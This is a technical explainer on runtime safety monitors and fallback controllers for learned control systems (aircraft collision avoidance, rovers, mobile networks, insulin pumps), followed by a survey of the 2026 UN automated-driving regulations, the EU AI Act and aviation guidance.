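Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force and NASA. The company's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch repeated the higher figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16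 pilot deaths, and the laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes.

These figures come from the developers and don't include crashes that the system failed to prevent. The flights also had correct navigation data, so the figures are little evidence of how the system would perform under attack. But they show that a simple manoeuvre, started late enough not to be a nuisance, can save aircraft in service.

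Making the system take over late enough took a lot of work. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers concluded that a takeover would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

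Delay and sensor error therefore require an early takeover, but users want a late one. In the load example, a trigger at 1.05 can cause a takeover when the true deviation is 0.95, although the fallback could recover from almost 1.5. A rough estimate of the recoverable set makes unnecessary takeovers more likely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching rules calculated in advance need little computing time but become overcautious when the safety certificate they rely on is restrictive.

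### Neural Simplex and shielding

Phan and colleagues' system retrained the rover's network while the fallback was driving, which happened in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. The retraining heavily penalized any command that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set. They then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, the network reached the target in 865 runs and would have triggered the fallback in 100. After about 71,000 updates, it reached the target in 970 and would have triggered the fallback in 8. Another 3 million samples of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the network might trigger the fallback more often on an unfamiliar course.

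A shield checks each action proposed by a policy trained by reinforcement learning and replaces any that are unsafe, while the policy stays in control. Phan and colleagues describe an early version built from a temporal-logic specification and a model of the system. This version requires a finite number of states and actions, so engineers must first divide a continuous system into cells.

A policy trained with a shield can come to depend on it. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum in two ways. Some learned from the safe actions that replaced their unsafe ones, and others received a penalty for each unsafe action. When tested without a shield, the first group issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, and the second group never did. This was one small task, and a shield that always stays on would have protected both groups. But the result is a reason to test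 a policy without its shield before relying on the shield less.

### Learned control in mobile networks

In O-RAN, an open design for mobile networks, programs from different companies adjust the radio cells. Al-Eryani puts the faster control loops at 10 milliseconds to 1 second. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), engineers commonly train learned policies for these networks offline, then allow only limited, monitored changes in the live network, where every experiment affects customers.

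*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a shield with two stages. The first corrects actions that break a simple formula, for example by scaling down an allocation that exceeds the available capacity. The second handles service-quality rules that depend on the state of the network. If an action looks unsafe, the second stage replaces it with a stored action that was safe in the most similar earlier situation. That similarity doesn't prove the stored action is safe now, so the second stage is weaker than a verified fallback.

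Applying a decision can take much longer than computing it. In *FAROS* (2026), a learned controller that divides network capacity between services took between 1 and 1.8 milliseconds on average to compute a decision, not counting data transport, scheduling or the time to apply the decision. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, measured the time to apply a decision 750 times on a 5G test system with simulated radio, and found a median of 265 milliseconds and a maximum of 339.

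If each step in the load example lasted 100 milliseconds, a 339-millisecond delay would take up to four steps, and the trigger for a reading error of 0.1 would be at 0.76. With 10-millisecond steps, the delay would take 34 steps and no trigger would work. The measured delay came from reloading a file, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang expect a production network to need a new measurement.

They themselves studied a conflict between two rule-based programs. One protected a service that needed fast responses, and the other saved energy by reducing total capacity, so each kept reversing the other's changes. A change took about 7 seconds to show up in the next decision, mostly because the programs acted only every 5 seconds. An arbiter therefore made them wait 8 seconds before changing the same setting again, and it rejected combinations that exceeded the capacity limit. The share of measurements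 in which a second service had too little throughput fell from 40.2% to 0.3%. The first service still missed its response target most of the time.

Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, argue that such conflicts are the main gap in runtime assurance for networks, since a monitor may approve an action that another program then makes unsafe. In the load example, if a second program could add 0.05 to the deviation at every step, the fallback would have only 0.10 per step left. The recoverable set would shrink from 1.5 to 1.0, and the trigger would move from 1.05 to 0.55.

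### Why the guarantee survives retraining

The trigger calculation uses only one fact about the learned controller, that its command never exceeds 0.05. Software can enforce this limit by capping the command. The network's weights don't appear in the proof, so the trigger at 1.05 remains correct even if engineers retrain the network every night or while it runs. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main benefits of runtime assurance.

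The new network must stay within the old limits, though. If its commands could reach 0.1, the trigger would have to move to 0.96. A larger network that shares a processor with the monitor could also delay the switch, and a delay of one extra step would move the trigger to 0.90.

Retraining can also make the system less useful without making it less safe. Phan and colleagues tested this with a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. They deliberately stopped training early, and the resulting network would have triggered the switch to the fallback in all 1,000 test runs. The switch would have protected the patient from an overdose, but the fallback would have kept interrupting treatment. After 61 updates, the network never triggered the switch.

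The alternative, incremental re-verification, proves that the new network itself is safe and reuses the parts of the old proof that still hold. Suppose a collision-avoidance network's preferred advisory leads all others by at least 0.3 points throughout some region, and an analysis of the new weights shows that no score has changed by more than 0.1. The lead is still at least 0.1, so the network gives the same advisory and the old proof holds in that region. Only regions where the lead was 0.2 or less need a new check. The safe region of weights that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute serves a similar purpose, because it shows in advance which updates need no new proof.

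A re-verified controller causes no takeovers and needs no fallback. But the usual limits of network verifiers apply, and each check must finish before the new weights are used. The rover's 71,000 updates took about two hours of simulated driving. Verifying every update would take 45 hours, even at the 2.3 seconds per check that CORA took for the easier of its two robot-navigation controllers. It makes more sense to keep the fallback during learning and verify only the final network.

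### Tasks with no safe fallback

An aeroplane can't stay safe by stopping, as a rover can, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circular holding pattern as its safe state, provided it has enough room to circle. Handling two dangers at once is harder. They describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft might enter a forbidden zone to avoid hitting the ground.

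The artificial pancreas has an even weaker fallback, which can turn off the insulin pump but can't remove insulin already in the body. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback before the learned controller gives an excessive dose. The safe range for blood glucose in the study is 4 to 11 mmol/L, but the recoverable set covers only the lower limit. If the pump stays off for long, glucose can rise above 11. For a task like this, a proof about the learned controller would be much more useful than the ability to switch to a fallback.

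### When the switch reads false data

The trigger at 1.05 allows for errors of up to 0.1. If an attacker can lower the reading by 0.5, the true deviation may be 1.55 when the reading reaches the trigger. Two steps later it may be 1.98, and after the fallback acts once at full strength, it is 2.03. The cell is then outside the safe set, even though the switch and the fallback both worked as designed.

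Al-Eryani studied such attacks in a simulated ring of six radio cells with eight measurement channels. Six channels carried data derived from phones, and two carried counters from inside the base stations. The attacker influenced the learned controller and falsified two channels, one more than this layout could tolerate under the sensor-redundancy condition from the drone case. The readings were then consistent with both a safe and an unsafe state. The table compares four monitors. Overload starts at a deviation of 1.

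| Monitor | Fallback takes over | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the state the attacker prefers | Never | 52.9 |
| Refuses to choose between the two states | Step 5 | 0.228 |
| Switches if any plausible state passes the trigger | Step 13 | 0.580 |
| Same rule, applied to an out-of-date state | Step 18 | 18.5 |

The third monitor is the best of these because it stays safe and switches later than the second. The fourth failed because it worked out what the state had been several readings earlier and, unlike the drone's filter, did not project it forward. The cell left the safe set at step 16, two steps before the takeover.

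Even with the third monitor, an attacker can force the fallback controller to take over at any time by driving the state to the trigger, much as a spoofer can force the drone to stop. Auto GCAS has a related weakness because it does not activate when a system that supports it has failed. This is sensible for ordinary faults, but an attacker who could make a sensor appear broken might turn the protection off.

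Cryptography doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker with enough phones can create real congestion and report it truthfully. In that case, the monitor at least has accurate readings and can switch to the fallback controller in time. Protecting against false readings requires measurements that the attacker can't influence. With three trusted counters in Al-Eryani's ring, the monitor could work out the true state even if all six phone-based channels were false. With two counters, it could tolerate two false channels if the counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one if they were on opposite sides of the ring.

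A narrower safety rule also lets the monitor tolerate more false channels, because it only has to detect when that rule is about to be broken. With the two counters on opposite sides, the monitor tolerated one false channel when the rule covered every cell, two when it covered a single cell, and three when it covered the total load. These limits assume noiseless readings and instant switching, so a real network would need extra margin for noise and delay.

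## What the 2026 UN regulation on automated driving asks for

An engineer who has proved that a fallback can always stop a car must still persuade the authority that approves cars for the road. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, voted for the first global rules on self-driving vehicles. The rules require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They leave much of the choice of evidence to the manufacturer.

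### Two texts with different legal force

WP.29 voted on the same requirements twice because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 under a 1998 one. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation 185, all in favor. Under the regulation, a manufacturer whose vehicle is approved in one of these countries can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted for the GTR, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the GTR as a non-binding template that each country may turn into domestic law.

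Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July gives the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13) object.

The United States may never adopt the GTR into law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that US vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and that manufacturers certify their own vehicles without waiting for an authority's approval. China told the drafting group that it was writing a national regulation based on the GTR but with more detailed provisions, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

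Both texts cover systems that perform the whole driving task, including those that let drivers look away but may ask them to take over. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Sidley lists these as geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. This description roughly corresponds to the starting states $X_0$ and disturbances $D$ in a formal guarantee. The list doesn't include the attacks $A$, which the rules treat separately under cybersecurity.

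### What the manufacturer has to show

The safety case must show that the system is free from "unreasonable risk". The system must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither test requires that failure be impossible, so the legal standard is weaker than a worst-case guarantee. It is also broader, because it covers the whole vehicle in traffic, not just a model of one controller.

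Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its car will not run into the vehicle ahead at 108 km/h. With the numbers from the safe-distance rule, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| A gap of 89.8 m is enough if the claims below hold | Formal proof |
| The car responds within 0.5 s | Timing analysis of software and brakes |
| The car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Track tests on wet and dry roads |
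| No vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s² | Measurements of other vehicles |
| The measured speed of the vehicle ahead is wrong by at most 3 m/s | Road data, simulation and attack tests |

The proof establishes only the claim in the first row. An assessor who accepts the proof still has to judge the other four claims, and an attack on the sensors could make the last one false.

The rules also require a safety management system, which sets out how the company finds and controls risks from development until the vehicle leaves service. Sidley notes that both the company and outsiders must audit it periodically. Good management makes it more likely that somebody notices when an assumption fails, but it doesn't prove that a particular car is safe.

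Testing combines simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible, and authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests. Credibility mattered for the camera-guided aircraft too, because the proof was about generated images and its value depended on how closely they matched real ones.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities. In the example, the fleet's records might show that the measured speed is sometimes wrong by 5 m/s. The required gap would then be 96.3 metres, and the manufacturer would have to change either the car or the argument.

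The vehicle must also store safety-relevant data and protect the records from manipulation. But if the sensors are attacked, the records may contain only the false readings.

### Traffic rules, faults and attacks

The automated driving system (ADS) must comply with traffic law, and its driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", according to the draft GTR quoted by Sidley. When a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity".

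The first clause looks like a temporal-logic formula that begins with "always", but a verifier would need a definition of "cause". Even simpler terms, such as "road user", led to arguments. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records a May 2026 proposal to count animals as road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. The draft already listed animal behaviours that matter for driving.

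Mutual recognition creates another difficulty, because a German authority's approval would also count in Japan, where people drive on the left under a different statute. The German authority could examine a formula for section 4(1) of the StVO, but a proof for German roads would have to be redone with the Japanese rules. The same problem arises within the United States, where traffic law varies by state. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on following the laws of several jurisdictions, according to documents that GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

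The system must also cope with failures. If it can't continue, it brings the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", typically a stop, which is the legal counterpart of a fallback controller. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed open questions about this condition, including how to define it, how to assess its risk and what the vehicle must do afterwards. These provisions are more useful when a camera goes dark than when a camera or receiver keeps producing plausible but false readings, because the system may not detect false readings as a failure.

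Inside Global Tech reports that systems must incorporate cybersecurity, and that the separate UN Regulations 155 and 156 cover the management of cybersecurity and software updates. None of the legal summaries mentions a numerical limit on what a sensor attacker can do. To prove anything about attacks, a manufacturer would therefore have to choose a threat model and defend that choice in its safety case.

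### Reaction time and formal proof

According to Sidley, the draft GTR sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements, so it has no general deadline in milliseconds for a car to react. A manufacturer can derive a deadline from its safe distance, as in the table above, and support it with a timing analysis.

Some time limits also lack a clear starting point. To hand control back to the driver, a system first gives a warning and then begins to switch itself off. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council pointed out that the text doesn't clearly define when this procedure begins. Two engineers measuring the same handover could therefore disagree about whether it was late. The four countries and the council proposed that an advance warning should not count as the start, and that the car should go to its mitigated risk condition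 if the driver isn't ready when the time runs out.

The framework appears to permit formal proof without requiring it. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the approach as technology-neutral, and a proof fits into an argument made of claims and evidence. The summaries by Sidley, Inside Global Tech and Gardner list simulation, track tests and road tests as the means of validation, but not proof. Gardner adds that no single method is sufficient, so a manufacturer with a complete proof of its controller would still have to test the car.

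### Regulation 157's cut-in formula

An older UN rule sets a pass mark in numbers. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car stays in its lane on a motorway while the driver may look away. Its general duty resembles the new one: the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable", in the text that Lexploria reproduces. For a car that cuts in, the regulation then defines when the collision counts as preventable. The system must avoid it if

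$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\cdot 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}.$$

TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by the closing speed $v_{\text{rel}}$. It is measured when the newcomer's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking. The duty applies if the newcomer keeps a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

The original version of Regulation 157 allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Suppose the automated car drives at that speed and another cuts in at 24 km/h, so the closing speed is 10 m/s. The limit is

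$$\frac{10}{12}+0.35 = 1.18\ \text{s},$$

which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. Of this, 8.3 metres is the distance the car needs to lose its excess speed at 6 m/s², and 3.5 metres is what it gains on the other car during the fixed 0.35 seconds. If the newcomer cuts in at 13 metres, the automated car must avoid a collision. At 10 metres the formula no longer requires it to.

The four-task software chain in the timing example could take up to 475 milliseconds to react. If the car started to react only when the tyre reached the measuring point, it would brake 125 milliseconds too late. From a gap of 11.8 metres, it would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 14 km/h. But the sideways movement was visible 0.72 seconds earlier, so a car that responds to it has up to 1.07 seconds in total. The chain leaves about 0.6 seconds of that for recognising the manoeuvre and building up brake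 pressure.

An attack that slows perception could use up all of this time. With the 2.5-second bound calculated from the SlowTrack measurements, the car might not brake at all, because the collision would come 1.9 seconds after the sideways movement became visible.

An engineer can turn this criterion directly into a specification, and a verifier can look for a counterexample. Two laboratories that measure the same cut-in should reach the same verdict. But the formula covers a single manoeuvre under fixed assumptions, so a car could pass every such test and still fail to detect a person on the road.

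### School buses and tickets for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had trouble with the much simpler rule that drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, and stay stopped until the signals are off. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November. Waymo changed its software in November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The district reported more violations after the software change, and the National Transportation Safety Board also opened an investigation in January 2026.

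In temporal logic the rule takes one line, with the operator "until":

$$G(\text{approaches stopped bus with signals on} \Rightarrow \text{waits}\ U\ \text{signals off})$$

A verifier could check that a planner obeys this formula, but the car still has to recognise the bus and its signals. The violations also show why comparisons with human drivers can mislead. A fleet might have fewer crashes than careful humans overall and still break one rule repeatedly, and a safety case based mainly on crash rates might not reveal this until a child is hurt.

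The violations also show why reports from outside the company matter. In Austin, the district had video from cameras on its own buses. A manufacturer that relies only on its cars to report violations won't learn about the ones they fail to detect.

Traffic tickets normally go to a driver, which has been a problem for police when a car has none. California's Assembly Bill 1777, signed in 2024, lets officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer of a driverless car from July 2026. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. These notices could help show which rules the cars break, although they record only violations that an officer sees.

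### The AI Act and aviation guidance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers attacks more explicitly than the UN rules. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must address threats that include inputs designed to make a model err. Like the UN rules, though, Article 15 leaves the threat model undefined, because it doesn't specify how large a perturbation the system must withstand.

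The article also doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own approval laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For the systems the article does cover, the original timetable began in August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for most of them, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to a headline on the site of the European transport partnership ERTICO, the package has entered into force.

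Aviation guidance comes closer to asking for proofs like those about ACAS Xu. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate and to show that the network behaves stably within them, and it treats formal methods as one possible way to do so. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for the same purpose, ARP6983/ED-324. Regulators can ask for proof more easily in aviation because some aircraft systems, like ACAS Xu, have only a few numerical inputs, while an automated car has to perceive streets full of people.

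### Safety cases or fixed pass marks

The best argument for safety cases is that no list of tests can cover all of driving. A manufacturer can tune its software to pass a known list, and a rule written for one technology may not suit the next. WP.29 chose to rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators supported the draft's emphasis on performance over prescription (AAMVA, 2026).

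This flexibility also helps formal verification, because a safety case, unlike a fixed test, can include a proof. For example, it can combine a proof about the brakes with statistics about the camera. An assessor can then ask what happens if one of the assumptions is false.

The same freedom lets manufacturers choose a convenient benchmark. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows several ways to define the competent and careful driver, with no presumption that any one is better. Suppose a company models a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.75 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this driver needs 15.8 metres to avoid a collision. A driver who brakes equally hard but after 1.5 seconds needs 23.3 metres. If a car cuts in 20 metres ahead and the automated car hits it, the crash counts as avoidable under the first model but not the second.

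The assessors also need clear instructions. In a paper from 30 September 2026, the United Kingdom found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessments with no matching requirement. It asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it or remove it. The detailed guidance won't settle this before the regulation takes effect, because it will be adopted about two months afterwards, in March 2027, at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

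Splitting the work between companies could make the argument harder to check. The United Kingdom is considering whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeated assessments, but according to the British paper, companies may withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. In the safe-distance example, the proof needs both the software's response time, which the supplier knows, and the braking rate, which the carmaker knows, so neither company could support the claim alone.

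Learned systems raise the same concern within a single company. In October 2026, Japan asked how the rules should treat cars that use one AI model for the whole driving task, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find the cause of a crash. It suggested identifying the issues before considering whether such systems need their own requirements. The Netherlands proposed that manufacturers manage AI through an audited process covering data, development, changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that the authorities would not have to re-approve every model update. However, a good process can still produce a network worse than the one it replaces, so a manufacturer would have a stronger argument if it also kept a verified fallback whose proof still holds after retraining, or checked the new weights.

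The safety case could include a few numerical limits without a return to a fixed list of tests. The European Commission has studied measures that might give early warning of danger, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large driving dataset. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, its measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead rated the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, and its measure based on time to collision did so 83.2% of the time. These measures are useful for monitoring a fleet but too unreliable to decide whether one car is safe.

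For well-understood situations such as a cut-in, a minimum like the one in Regulation 157 seems worth keeping alongside the safety case. It gives engineers a definite requirement to prove, and it stops a manufacturer from choosing a hypothetical driver with slower reactions as the benchmark. Attacks on sensors are harder to handle this way, because attackers can learn from a published limit what they have to exceed. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework. Work on the next phase is due to start in The Hague in December 2026.
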